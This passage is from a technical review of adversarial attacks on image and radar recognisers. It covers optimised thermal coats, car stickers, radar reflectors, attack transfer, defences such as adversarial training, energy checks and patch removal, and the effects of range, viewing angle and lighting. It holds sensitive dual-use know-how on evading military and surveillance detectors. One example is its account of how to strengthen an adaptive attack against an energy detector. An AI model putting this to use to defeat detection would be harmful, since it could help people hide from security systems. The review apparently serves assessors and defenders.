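| Ordinary | 4.7% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
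| Random squares | 38.2% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Optimised squares | 86.4% | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The optimised coat's success rate was 54 percentage points higher than the random coat's, both indoors and outdoors. The 6,000 images are far from independent, since they show only eight people, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The threshold of 0.7 favours the attacker, since the success rate fell at lower thresholds in digital tests, though the optimised coat still did much better than the random one at every threshold.

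At 5 m the success rate was above 77% from all 11 directions around the body. With the wearer facing the camera, it stayed above 78% from 3 m to 8 m and dropped quickly beyond that. The rate declined from 83% to 78% over five hours of wear. Crossed arms covered the squares on the chest and reduced the rate from 81% to 61% for people standing and from 78% to 56% for people sitting. Zhu and colleagues warn that in weather above about 30 °C the squares become nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades.

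The tests varied the viewing direction around the body, but the paper reports no separate results for views from above, so these rates are a poor guide to how the coat would perform against a drone.

### A patch that changes its pattern

*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reports both simulations and a working 24-cell array. Most of the researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology. Each cell's emissivity changes by 0.32 when the voltage across it changes. The array is meant to switch between a pattern optimised for vegetation and one optimised for buildings, because the background affects which patterns work.

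They first made fixed patches from aluminium foil and insulating tape. YOLOv5, with a fairly strict threshold of 0.3, found 98.7% of people without a patch at 2 to 8 m, from straight ahead and 45° to either side. With a general-purpose patch, the attack succeeded 94.5% of the time indoors. They then tested patches outdoors, followed by the switchable array:

| Pattern | Foil, countryside | Foil, city | Array, countryside | Array, city |
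|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82.4% | 52.8% | not reported | not reported |
| For countryside | 91.2% | 31.0% | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| For city | 68.6% | 80.4% | 68.6% | 56.3% |

Matching the pattern to the background helped in every comparison. But when both used the matching pattern, the array did worse than foil by 9 points in the countryside and 24 in the city. The array has coarser cells than the foil patches, and its emissivity changes only modestly.

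The array averages 69% over the two settings if it always uses the right pattern, and about 62% if it keeps either pattern for both. The general foil patch, which is cheap and never switches, averages 68%, so the array was barely better in this test. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.55% for switching, but the array's best result in the body of the paper is 82.35%.

The array's results probably come from few images, since all four percentages fit counts of 42 and 35 out of 51 in the countryside, and 27 and 20 out of 48 in the city. If the samples were that small, chance could plausibly explain either gain from switching on its own, though both gains are in the same direction. The outdoor results also include no array set to a random or uniform pattern.

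Chen and colleagues measured a difference of 2 to 3 °C in apparent temperature between high- and low-emissivity cells. The grey-surface formula gives the same difference for cells at 300 K if their surroundings are about 8 °C cooler. If the cells faced a clear sky at 250 K, the difference would be more than 10 °C. A patch worn on the chest mostly reflects the ground, trees and walls, so its pattern is fainter than it would be on a vehicle roof.

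### Cars with engines

Part of the Tsinghua group had tested an attack on real cars two years before the 2026 clothing study. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, built a 3-D infrared model of a Mercedes-Benz A200L car with its engine running, and optimised the outlines of five low-emissivity stickers. They filmed two full-size cars, one black and one white, on a sunny day at about 25 °C. Each car carried the optimised stickers, randomly cut stickers and no stickers in turn. The detector was Faster R-CNN, whose parameters the attacker knew, with a threshold of 0.6:

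| Condition | No stickers | Random stickers | Optimised stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2.1% | 18.3% | 96.3% |
| 1:24 model car | 19.1% | 35.4% | 84.9% |
| Full-size cars, engines running | 0.7% | 6.2% | 91.5% |
| Full-size cars, engines off for an hour | 1.9% | 5.7% | 88.4% |

This is the strongest thermal result on a vehicle. The random stickers had little effect, so most of the success came from the optimised shapes rather than from just putting foil on a car. The result also shows that a running engine doesn't necessarily defeat such a pattern. However, the images came from 30 videos of two cars of the same model.

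The tests on full-size cars covered a narrower range of viewing angles than the paper's emphasis on "full-angle" attacks suggests. In simulation, the camera moved from the horizon to directly overhead, and a turntable gave similar coverage of the model car. For the full-size cars, the camera stood on a tripod 1 to 2 m high, so the 91.5% result is for a camera near the ground and doesn't cover a drone's view. Zhu and colleagues simulated distances of 1 to 8 m but don't state the distances for the real cars.

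The reported results also combine tests in open and underground car parks. Underground, the stickers would have reflected a ceiling at roughly air temperature instead of the sky, so their contrast with the cooler panels should have been much weaker. Separate results for the two sites would have shown how much the attack depends on a cold sky.

Long and colleagues put printed foam boards on vehicle roofs and filmed the vehicles from drones with visible and thermal cameras. They report that the attack carried over to different scenes, views and apparent sizes. The target detector uses both visible and thermal images, so the attack's success doesn't show how well the thermal pattern would work alone.

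Other vehicle tests were not done in the field. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches With Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports more than 90% success in physical tests on pedestrian and vehicle detectors, but Zhu and colleagues note that the cars were models without engines. *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (2023) averaged 42.5% success against vehicle detectors, with about 306 queries per attack. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) reached 77.4% with lines, 82.2% with triangles and 50.4% with ellipses. The vehicle tests in these last two papers appear to be digital.

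### Military vehicles in recorded images

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) used the sensor closest to a military one. The study comes from TNO, the Dutch research organisation behind one of the early aircraft patches. It used mid-wave infrared video, which is usually recorded with cooled detectors, of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 and a ZSU-23-4. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 m across, at distances from 1 to 4.5 km, by day and by night.

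The researchers trained YOLOv3 on this footage and optimised one faint pattern to add to every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 grey levels. A pattern optimised only on vehicles at 1.5 km lowered mean average precision by a median of more than 95% at the other distances. One optimised on two vehicles was as effective against the other seven. The researchers also compared the pattern with random noise and with a shuffled version of itself to check whether its structure mattered.

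The pattern covers the whole frame, including the background, so attaching material to a tank could not reproduce it. An attacker would need the detector's parameters to design it and access to the video stream to use it. Van Lier and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because military systems have several layers of security, though they think its consequences could be severe.

In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) attacked a detector trained on an older military infrared dataset. The dataset has ten types of target, which the paper identifies only by number, and some images were taken from up to 3.4 km away. They applied a one-step pixel attack, also digital, to the area around each target and report that performance fell by over 40%, but they don't link that figure to a specific size of pixel change.

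Two of these seven studies of vehicles or military targets are field demonstrations, both on civilian vehicles. A third used physical scale models, and the other four apparently only edited images. None of the seven tested a ship, aircraft or drone as the target, and none put a physical pattern in front of a cooled military sensor. Other researchers may have run such tests, particularly in classified work.

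### From people to vehicles

The pedestrian tests make it plausible that thermal detectors in general rely on an unbroken warm shape, and the car test supports this. But the success rates from the pedestrian tests don't apply to vehicles, which differ from people in ways that could help or hinder an attack.

A vehicle has large, rigid panels, so a pattern on it doesn't fold like clothing or disappear behind crossed arms. It also has a much wider range of temperatures. Suppose that a material with an emissivity of 0.5 covers part of a side panel at 300 K and part of an engine cover at 350 K, both reflecting a sky at 250 K. By the grey-surface formula, the material appears at 278 K on the panel and at 312 K on the engine cover. It therefore looks cold on the panel and warm on the engine cover, though the pattern may have been optimised as if both areas would look equally dark.

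Hot exhausts are an even bigger problem for the attacker in the mid-wave band than in the long-wave band. An ideal radiator at 500 K emits about 7 times as much as one at 300 K at a long-wave wavelength of 10 µm, and about 120 times as much at a mid-wave wavelength of 4 µm. A mid-wave detector may therefore find a vehicle by its exhaust even when a pattern breaks up the rest of its outline. In the papers that identify the camera or band, all the physical tests on people used long-wave sensors.

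The contrast also changes through the day because a parked vehicle warms and cools at a different rate from the ground around it. At some point each morning and evening, the two may have nearly the same apparent temperature. A low-emissivity patch that blended into cool ground at dawn could stand out sharply in the afternoon. Driving also heats the engine, tyres or tracks. Zhu and colleagues tested their attack with the engine running and with it switched off for an hour, and the success rate changed by only 3 percentage points. That result is encouraging for an attacker, but it covers one small car in mild weather, not a tank after a long march or a vehicle that has stood outside all night.

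A useful field test would film the same military vehicle with optimised patches, with randomly placed patches and with none. It would repeat each of these by day and by night, before the engine is started, while it idles and after a drive. The camera would need to be raised and to work in the same wavelength band as the system being assessed.

### Optimised patterns and plain heat suppression

Armies already use nets, insulation and coatings to reduce thermal contrast. *A field-based method for evaluating thermal properties of static and mobile camouflage* (2018) describes how to measure the result outdoors. A net that brings a vehicle close to the temperature of its background makes the vehicle harder to find, both for any detector and for a person watching the screen. An optimised pattern instead disturbs the features that a particular model uses, so it can leave the vehicle obvious to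 a person.

In the controlled tests, optimised patterns worked much better than random ones at short range. In the clothing test, random insulating squares raised the miss rate by 15 to 19 percentage points over ordinary clothing, and optimising their positions added another 54. On the full-size cars with engines running, random stickers added about 6 points and optimisation another 85. More insulation was not always better. In Zhu and colleagues' digital tests, success fell slightly once the coat had more than a certain number of squares. In their earlier work, fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect, perhaps because a completely insulated person becomes a cold figure with a recognisable human outline.

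None of these tests included a net or coating designed to match the background, so they don't show whether an optimised pattern works better than good thermal camouflage. At long range, the camouflage is likely to work better. When a vehicle covers only a few pixels, the warm and cold parts of a pattern blur together, and the detector receives little more than their average. The pattern then conceals the vehicle only to the extent that this average matches the background.

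## Attacks on unknown and defended recognisers

Most of the success rates so far come from experiments on undefended recognisers whose parameters the attacker knew. An adversary facing a military system would normally know much less, and the system's designers may have prepared for an attack. Limited knowledge and defences both usually lower the success rate, by an amount that depends on how closely the attacker's surrogate model resembles the target and whether the attacker has planned for the defence.

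### Why an attack can transfer

An attack changes an image in a direction that raises the surrogate's loss. The same change also raises the target's loss if the two models' gradients point in roughly the same direction. For a small change of overall size $r$ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{target}}\approx r\,\|g_{\text{target}}\|\cos\theta$$

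where $g_{\text{target}}$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ the angle between the two gradients. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.1, the attacker gets a tenth of the white-box effect, or needs a change ten times as large. That is still far better than chance. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64, or 0.016, with the gradient.

Peng and colleagues calculated this cosine for surrogates trained on synthetic radar images and targets trained on measured ones. It was small but positive for most images, which they attribute to both image sets showing the same vehicles.

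Some of the most detailed evidence on why models share weaknesses comes from deepfake detection. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 pairings of surrogate and target among 60 models that detect AI-manipulated media. Attacks transferred better when the two models shared training data or a backbone, the main body of the network. Which of these mattered more depended on the attack. Attacks built on one surrogate could work well even when those built on another rarely succeeded, or when the average success rate across many surrogates was low. Keeping a model's details secret is therefore not enough to show that it is robust.

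Preprocessing can affect an attack's success as much as the network does. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* took pixel attacks computed on enlarged radar images, shrank the images to their original size and enlarged them again. This cut the average fooling rate of PGD, one of these attacks, from 42.4% to 3.8%. Resizing did not affect the paper's own attack, SMGAA, which adds simulated scatterers at the original size.

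An attack's success also depends on which classes the target recogniser uses. If it only separates tracked from wheeled vehicles, making a T-72 look like a BMP-2 has no effect, because both are tracked. The radar tests below mostly avoid this problem by giving the surrogate and the target recogniser the same classes.

### Transfer between radar networks

The SMGAA paper compared several attacks on eight MSTAR networks, first on the network used for the optimisation and then on the other seven:

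| Attack | Known network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that works (C&W) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Faint change to every pixel (PGD) | 53.8% | 1.3% |
| Three simulated scatterers (SMGAA) | 87.2% | 25.7% |
| Smoothed change to vehicle and shadow | 85.6% | 38.3% |
| Large change to about 1% of pixels | 80.4% | 44.3% |

The C&W attack looks for the smallest change that makes the surrogate misclassify, which leaves no margin for a target network whose class boundaries differ slightly. PGD did poorly here partly because its perturbation limit was only about 1.4/255. Larger and more concentrated changes transferred better, which is encouraging for an attacker using reflectors, but SMGAA still lost about 60 points when transferred. Scatterers optimised on VGG11 did better than average, fooling the other seven networks 33.0% of the time, but a real attacker would not know in advance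 which surrogate to choose.

Lemeire and colleagues tested their reflector layouts, which don't require a known viewing direction, on five architectures. Layouts optimised on AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time and AConvNet itself 69.1% of the time. Layouts optimised on other surrogates fooled different networks less often than they fooled the surrogate itself. MobileNetV2 was the hardest target to fool, whichever surrogate they used.

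AlexNet may be easier to disturb with bright points. In the SMGAA experiments, one scatterer optimised for each network fooled AlexNet 67.3% of the time, AConvNet 60.4% and MobileNetV2 39.5%, the lowest rate among the eight networks. Lemeire and colleagues appear to have run their random-layout control, which gave 7.4%, only on AConvNet, so part of the 76.9% could come from any bright reflectors. MobileNetV2 doesn't resist all attacks, since faint PGD changes in the same SMGAA experiments fooled it every time but fooled AConvNet only 2.3% of the time.

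Vision transformers, a newer architecture than convolutional networks, are also vulnerable. A vision transformer divides an image into squares and uses an attention mechanism to determine how much each square influences the others. *MAS-PD* (2025) describes a black-box attack on these networks that ignores the part of the surrogate's gradient that passes through the attention mechanism. It also leaves out some squares at each step, which makes the attack less dependent on any one of them. On MSTAR, its average success rate was 68.82% against vision transformers and 67.14% against convolutional networks. Four standard attacks averaged no more than 50% against vision transformers and less than 40% against convolutional networks.

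Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, tested attacks on different parts of MSTAR images, using one surrogate model and seven target models. Attacks that changed both the vehicle and its shadow transferred better than those that changed only the vehicle. An attacker with reflectors could not use this finding, because a reflector in the radar shadow returns no echo.

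In all these radar tests, the "unknown" network was trained on MSTAR, like the surrogate. Lemeire and colleagues also used the same training procedure for all five networks. The surrogate and the target therefore learned from the same vehicles, radar and grass. Li and colleagues found that MSTAR networks take between a quarter and a half of their evidence from the ground, so some of the transfer probably depends on the ground the two networks have in common. The tests are fairly good evidence of what happens when an attacker doesn't know the architecture, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who lacks the training data.

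### When the attacker has only simulated images

Peng and colleagues tested this harder case with SAMPLE, a US Air Force dataset of 1,345 measured radar images, each paired with a synthetic image of the same vehicle from the same direction. The attacker trained a surrogate on the synthetic images, computed a perturbation for each one, and added it to the matching measured image. The eleven targets had trained only on measured images. With PGD and a limit of 16/255, the average success rates were:

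| Surrogate | Trained on measured images | Trained on synthetic images | Synthetic, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.6% | 17.6% | 46.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.4% | 39.0% | 52.7% |

Random noise changed fewer than 0.2% of the answers, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of these effects.

The improvement has two stages and uses no measured data. The attacker first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradient stays similar when noise is added to a synthetic image. The attacker then searches for settings that make the network respond more smoothly, scoring each by how similar the gradients are. This recovered most of the performance lost by not having measured data. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) adds a stage that fine-tunes the surrogate on more evenly distributed substitute data, and reports better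 transfer than earlier methods.

A surrogate could be useful even if it recognised real images poorly. ConvNeXt identified only 46% of the measured images, compared with 66% for ResNet-18, yet before the improvement its attacks transferred better. Architecture explains part of this, since the ConvNeXt surrogate fooled a target of the same design 82% of the time but a ResNet-18 target only 15% of the time.

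These rates assume that the attacker can simulate the right vehicle from the right direction and then edit the image file. Peng and colleagues argue that an adversary could work out the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing geometry from intelligence and intercepted signals. The attacks also altered images that the target networks had been trained on. Networks tend to be more confident about such images, so new images might be easier to attack. SAMPLE covers only 70° of azimuth, and its measured images come from the MSTAR collection, so even this test did not involve a different radar.

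### Transfer between overhead and thermal detectors

Patches for overhead detectors often lose less of their effect on detectors they weren't optimised on. The next table compares results on the detector used for optimisation with results on others. For *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, the first result is an average over all ten detectors, and the second is an average over all 90 pairings of a patch with a different detector.

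| Study | Measure | Known detector | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, patch on aircraft | Remaining average precision (AP) | 56.4% | 66.1% |
| The same study, patch beside aircraft | Remaining AP | 49.0% | 59.8% |
| *VFACamou* (2026), clothing | People hidden | 93.0% | 95.6% (Mask R-CNN), 40.3% (YOLOv3) |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), clothing | AP lost compared with a random pattern | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.37 on average, 0.18 to 0.51 by detector |
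| Shrestha and colleagues (2026), roof decal | Extra vehicles missed compared with an ordinary decal | 2.0 points | 1.7 to 2.5 points |

All these figures come from digital tests or rendered images. In the aircraft study, noise patches left an average AP of 91.5%, so patches on the aircraft kept about 70% of their effect beyond that of noise when tested on a different detector. The effect varied widely between detectors. Patches made for other detectors cut YOLOv2's AP to 26% on average, but left the newer Swin Transformer's at 83%, only 6 points below its result with noise patches. The study's headline black-box result, a drop of up to 85.48 points, is also for YOLOv2.

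The Voronoi pattern lost almost none of its effect on average when transferred to other detectors, but every detector was a version of YOLO trained on the same public photographs. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* also advises caution because it optimised the patterns on only one model. The roof decals barely affected the known detector, which is the only reason they also seem to transfer well.

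Physical attacks may transfer less well. Bagley and colleagues left out their physical tests on unknown models because the results were too poor. The strongest thermal result on a vehicle came from a white-box attack using stickers on real cars, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work on an unknown detector. Hu and colleagues designed their cold-pack pattern without knowing the detector's parameters, but their search needed repeated access to its scores.

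### Training on attacked images

The most direct defence is to put attacked images in the training set with their correct labels. Training then alternates between finding a change that raises the loss and adjusting the network's parameters $w$ to lower it again:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The SMGAA paper did this with AConvNet, adding three scatterers to every training image. To save time it used a weak version of the attack, with one starting point and 20 steps instead of 100 starting points and 90 steps. It also trained a separate network on PGD images. The accuracies were:

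| Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD, limit 4/255 | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on scatterers lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points and raised accuracy under a three-scatterer attack by 38 points, though the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. This training also made the network much more vulnerable to PGD, and training on PGD gave almost no protection against scatterers. A vendor's claim that a model is "adversarially trained" therefore means little unless the vendor names the attacks used in training.

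In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between kinds of attack when they tested SRAW, their image-bending attack, on a ResNet trained on PGD images. This training reduced PGD's fooling rate from 79% to 48%, but SRAW's only from 82% to 63%. They do not report the defended network's accuracy on clean images.

They also tried randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies that Brignac and colleagues used. It barely helped, leaving PGD at 77% and SRAW at 80%. Smoothing can also greatly reduce clean accuracy if the network has not learned to handle noise, as happened with Brignac and colleagues' classifier.

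### Detecting unusual inputs

Another defence leaves the recogniser's answer alone but raises an alarm when the input looks unlike the training data. Checking for low confidence is not enough, because attacked images often produce wrong answers with high confidence. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022) uses a quantity called the energy instead:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

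Here $f_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. Confidence depends only on the differences between raw scores, while energy also depends on their overall level. For example, two hypothetical images with raw scores (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5) would both get a confidence of 99.95% in the first class. Their energies would be about −10 and −4, so a detector that flags energies above −7 would flag only the second image. In tests on MSTAR, clean images tended to have lower energy than attacked ones.

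The method worked better than two older ones when the attack changed only the vehicle, as a physical attack might. It was weak against an iterated attack on the whole image. Fine-tuning the network to widen the energy gap left its accuracy on clean images roughly unchanged.

False alarms are the main drawback. The study set its threshold so that 95% of clean images passed and 5% triggered an alarm. At that rate, a system that processed 10,000 clean vehicle images a day would raise 500 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attacks. It might also flag ordinary images from new terrain, since they too differ from the training data.

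### Finding and removing patches

A patch occupies a limited area, so software can try to locate it, blank it out or fill it in, and then run the detector on the repaired image. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine such defences on person detection, using 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. They optimised the patches against the detectors themselves. Without a defence, average precision was 30.7%. A selection of the defences gave:

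| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean AP | Worst AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model of normal images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Segmentation | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained to find patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | Segmentation | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| DIFFender | Generative model of normal images | 56.2% | 12.0% |

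A defence's worst-case results matter more than its average, because an attacker can choose the patch. Some defences are also too slow for live video. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, while NutNet took 71 milliseconds.

NAPGuard located patches more precisely than any other method, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, restored more detections. Vendors who report only how often their software finds the patch therefore don't show how well it restores detections. Training existing defences on the benchmark's more varied patches improved their AP by 15.09%.

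Defences that remove part of an image can also make detection worse. Under attack, YOLOv7 still had an AP of 65.1% with no defence. This fell to 63.7% with NutNet and 56.5% with DIFFender, presumably because these defences also damaged useful parts of the image.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at up to 9 m. With the defences in place, AP was 30–50% lower when the camera was within 30° of straight ahead than at other angles.

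None of this shows how well the defences would work from the air. People are fairly large in these images, whereas Du and colleagues' roof patch would cover about 8 by 6 pixels at 15 cm per pixel. Blanking out a patch of that size would also remove much of the car's roof.

Two other methods in the benchmark are certified defences, which guarantee a result if the patches stay within a set size and number. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker exceeds those limits, for example with a pattern covering the ground around an aircraft.

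### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows the defence can include it in the optimisation. If software filters the image before recognition, the attacker computes the gradient through the filter as well. If it raises an alarm when a score $A$ is high, the attacker looks for a change that fools the recogniser and keeps $A$ low:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda A(x+\delta)$$

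where $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to avoiding the alarm. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Without such a test, a good result may only mean that attacks designed for an undefended model no longer work. Some defences also disrupt the gradient without removing the weakness. Rounding pixel values, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation.

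| Defence | Did the attack account for the defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scatterers | Apparently yes | 46.3% accuracy under three scatterers |
| Training on PGD, against SRAW | Not stated | 63% fooling rate |
| JPEG compression and smoothing, against SRAW | No adaptation described | 79% and 80% fooling rates |
| Energy check | Yes, but weakly | Under 10% success |
| Patch removal | Yes, in a separate test | Attacks substantially bypassed existing defences |

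The SMGAA paper does not explicitly say that it recomputed the attacks for each defended network. It probably did, since training on scatterers made PGD much more effective, and faint PGD changes computed on another network had almost no effect in its transfer tests.

The energy study did design an adaptive attack, using the energy as $A$ and setting $\lambda$ to 0.1. Success fell below 10%, which the study takes as preliminary evidence of robustness. But the attack may have failed because of its own design. If $p_i$ is the network's confidence in class $i$ and $y$ the correct class, the gradient that the attack follows is

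$$\nabla(L-\lambda E)=\big[(1+\lambda)p_y-1\big]\nabla f_y+(1+\lambda)\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla f_i$$

The first bracket is positive when $p_y$ exceeds 1/1.1, or about 91%. Above that confidence, the attack starts by raising the score of the correct class, since this is the easiest way to lower the energy. Networks are usually more confident than that on clean MSTAR images, which means that many of the attacks probably never changed the network's correct prediction. A competent attacker would first push the image into a wrong class and only then reduce its energy, or at least try several values of $\lambda$.

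Zheng and colleagues report the clearest results on adaptive attacks. Defences that used complex or random models, or properties common to all patches, resisted these attacks relatively well, but many of the others were defeated. The scores of around 76% for the three best defences come from patches optimised against the detector alone, so they are likely to overstate how well those defences would perform against an attacker who knows which one is in use.

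## Testing an attack across sensors, ranges and viewing angles

Even when an attacker has the right model and has planned for its defences, distance, haze, an oblique view and the camera's own processing all change the pattern before it reaches the detector. Few experiments vary one of these factors at a time, so simple optics is the best available guide to the effects of several of them.

### How much detail reaches the detector

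The roof sheet that Du and colleagues printed measured 1.189 by 0.841 m. Dividing by the ground sample distance gives its size in the image:

| Ground sample distance | Sheet in pixels | Finest repeating pattern the image can record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 119 × 84 | 2 cm |
| 10 cm | 12 × 8 | 20 cm |
| 30 cm | 4 × 3 | 60 cm |

The values in the last column follow because an image needs at least one pixel on the dark part of each repeat and one on the light part. The digital version of the pattern had 200 by 160 pixels, so at 30 cm each image pixel blends nearly 2,900 pattern pixels.

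A pixel records the average brightness of the ground it covers. If brightness rises and falls smoothly along the sheet, repeating every $p$ centimetres, and each pixel covers $g$ centimetres, the share of the contrast that remains is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi g/p)}{\pi g/p}\right|$$

| Pattern repeats every | 1 cm per pixel | 10 cm per pixel | 30 cm per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 98% | 0% | 0% |
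| 20 cm | 100% | 64% | 21% |
| 60 cm | 100% | 95% | 64% |
| 120 cm | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The 21% is misleading because pixels at that spacing are too far apart to resolve the stripes, and they record false stripes that repeat every 60 cm. Lens blur reduces contrast further. At 10 cm per pixel, a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel would leave 58% of the contrast in the 60 cm pattern and less than 1% in the 20 cm pattern.

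So fine patterns vanish, while broad areas of light and dark may survive but may not fool the detector. Coarse colour can have an effect, as Woo and Lee's nearly single-coloured strips did in image files. But a dozen pixels allow an attacker few patterns, and an optimised sheet may do little more than a plain one in a well-chosen colour.

### Range

Shrestha and colleagues show the effect of range most clearly, using a simulated roof decal. The table covers only views from almost directly above, to separate the effect of height from that of viewing angle. The results are for SegFormer-B0, the segmentation model whose parameters the attacker knew. The decal's size in pixels is calculated from the camera's focal length.

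| Camera height | 2 m decal spans about | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75 to 47 pixels | 47 of 68 (69%) |
| 30–40 m | 47 to 36 pixels | 10 of 55 (18%) |
| 40–50 m | 36 to 28 pixels | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| 50–63 m | 28 to 23 pixels | 2 of 55 (4%) |

An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the optimised pattern caused the loss. The images show only three vehicles, but a fall from 69% to 4% is unlikely to be due to chance.

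The attack failed long before the decal shrank to a few pixels. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of fine detail. This probably explains only part of it, because they had already smoothed the pattern for images at 5.6 cm per pixel. This camera produces that resolution from about 40 m, and most of the effect had gone by that distance. The pixel calculation therefore gives an assessor an upper limit on what the attacker can use, and a patch that spans 25 pixels may still have no effect.

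The result may not apply to detectors. The four that Shrestha and colleagues tested barely responded to the decal at any height, so the tests could not show whether height weakens the attack. However, in *EVD4UAV* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on vehicle detection from drones, attacks on detectors generally weakened as the patches shrank from 50 to 40 to 30 pixels square, especially at higher altitudes. Against Faster R-CNN at 90 m, the 30-pixel patch lost much of its effect.

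Range also changes the size of the pattern relative to the features the network has learned. In the digital example from Hartnett and colleagues, resizing the background while leaving the patch alone removed the attack's effect, as did shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size. A drone climbing 12% higher would shrink the patch by that amount, but it would shrink the vehicle too. Optimising over several sizes can help, as it did for the clothing designed by Yan and colleagues, but the sizes they used differed by a factor of only 1.5, equivalent to a drone moving between 60 and 90 m from the wearer. Their outdoor test varied the distance but pooled all the frames, so it can't show at what distance the clothing stopped working.

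### Oblique views

A roof patch loses area quickly as the camera moves away from the vertical. If the camera stays at the same height and looks down at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, its distance from the target grows by $1/\cos\theta$, which shrinks the patch in both directions. The tilt then compresses it by another factor of $\cos\theta$, so

$$\text{pixels on the patch}\;\propto\;\cos^3\theta$$

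At 45° the patch has 35% of the pixels it had from directly above, and at 60° it has 12.5%.

In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the segmenter missed 28.9% of vehicles within 10° of vertical, 17.2% between 20° and 30°, 4.0% between 40° and 50°, and none beyond 60°. These figures don't isolate the effect of angle, because the camera was also farther away in the more oblique views. The optimiser had used only views within 8° of vertical, and an attacker who expected oblique views would include them. The result therefore shows that this decal worked over a narrow range of views, but it doesn't establish a limit for all roof patches.

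A pattern covering the whole vehicle stays visible even when the roof is out of view. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, March 2026) tested one in a driving simulator from ten angles, ranging from level with the car to directly overhead. Across six detectors, the pattern lowered average precision (AP) from 0.61 to 0.07. The camera was never more than 20 m away, so the test covers viewing angle well but provides little evidence of how the pattern would perform at a drone's range.

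Radar attacks also depend on direction. Lemeire and colleagues point out that earlier simulations of attacks with reflectors assumed the attacker knew the radar's viewing angles.

### Shadow and changes of light

Lou and colleagues also ran the best test of lighting. They printed several teams' patterns as stickers, put them on a 1:24 model car and photographed each under strong, normal and low light, taking about 1,200 images per pattern. The figures are the average precision (AP) of the YOLOv3 detector, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. GCAC, GRAC and RAUCA-E2E are earlier patterns.

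| Pattern on the car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 |
| GRAC | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 |
| Lou and colleagues' new pattern | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 |

The detector found the plain car equally well in all three lighting conditions, so the differences come from the patterns. GCAC and RAUCA-E2E were almost equally effective in normal light, but GCAC lost most of its effect in low light, so a test in normal light alone would have missed the difference between them.

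The usual method of optimisation helps to explain such failures. Averaging the loss over many conditions lets a pattern do very well in most of them and fail in a few. Lou and colleagues instead concentrate on the conditions where the pattern is failing, which amounts to minimising

$$J=\tau\log\sum_c e^{L_c/\tau}$$

where $L_c$ is high when the detector still finds the car in condition $c$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the worst conditions dominate. With $\tau=1$ and losses of 1, 1 and 4, the third condition gets 91% of the weight instead of a third. In simulation this step reduced AP from 0.097 to 0.068, a modest gain. Without the part of the method that models how lighting changes the car's appearance, AP was 0.126.

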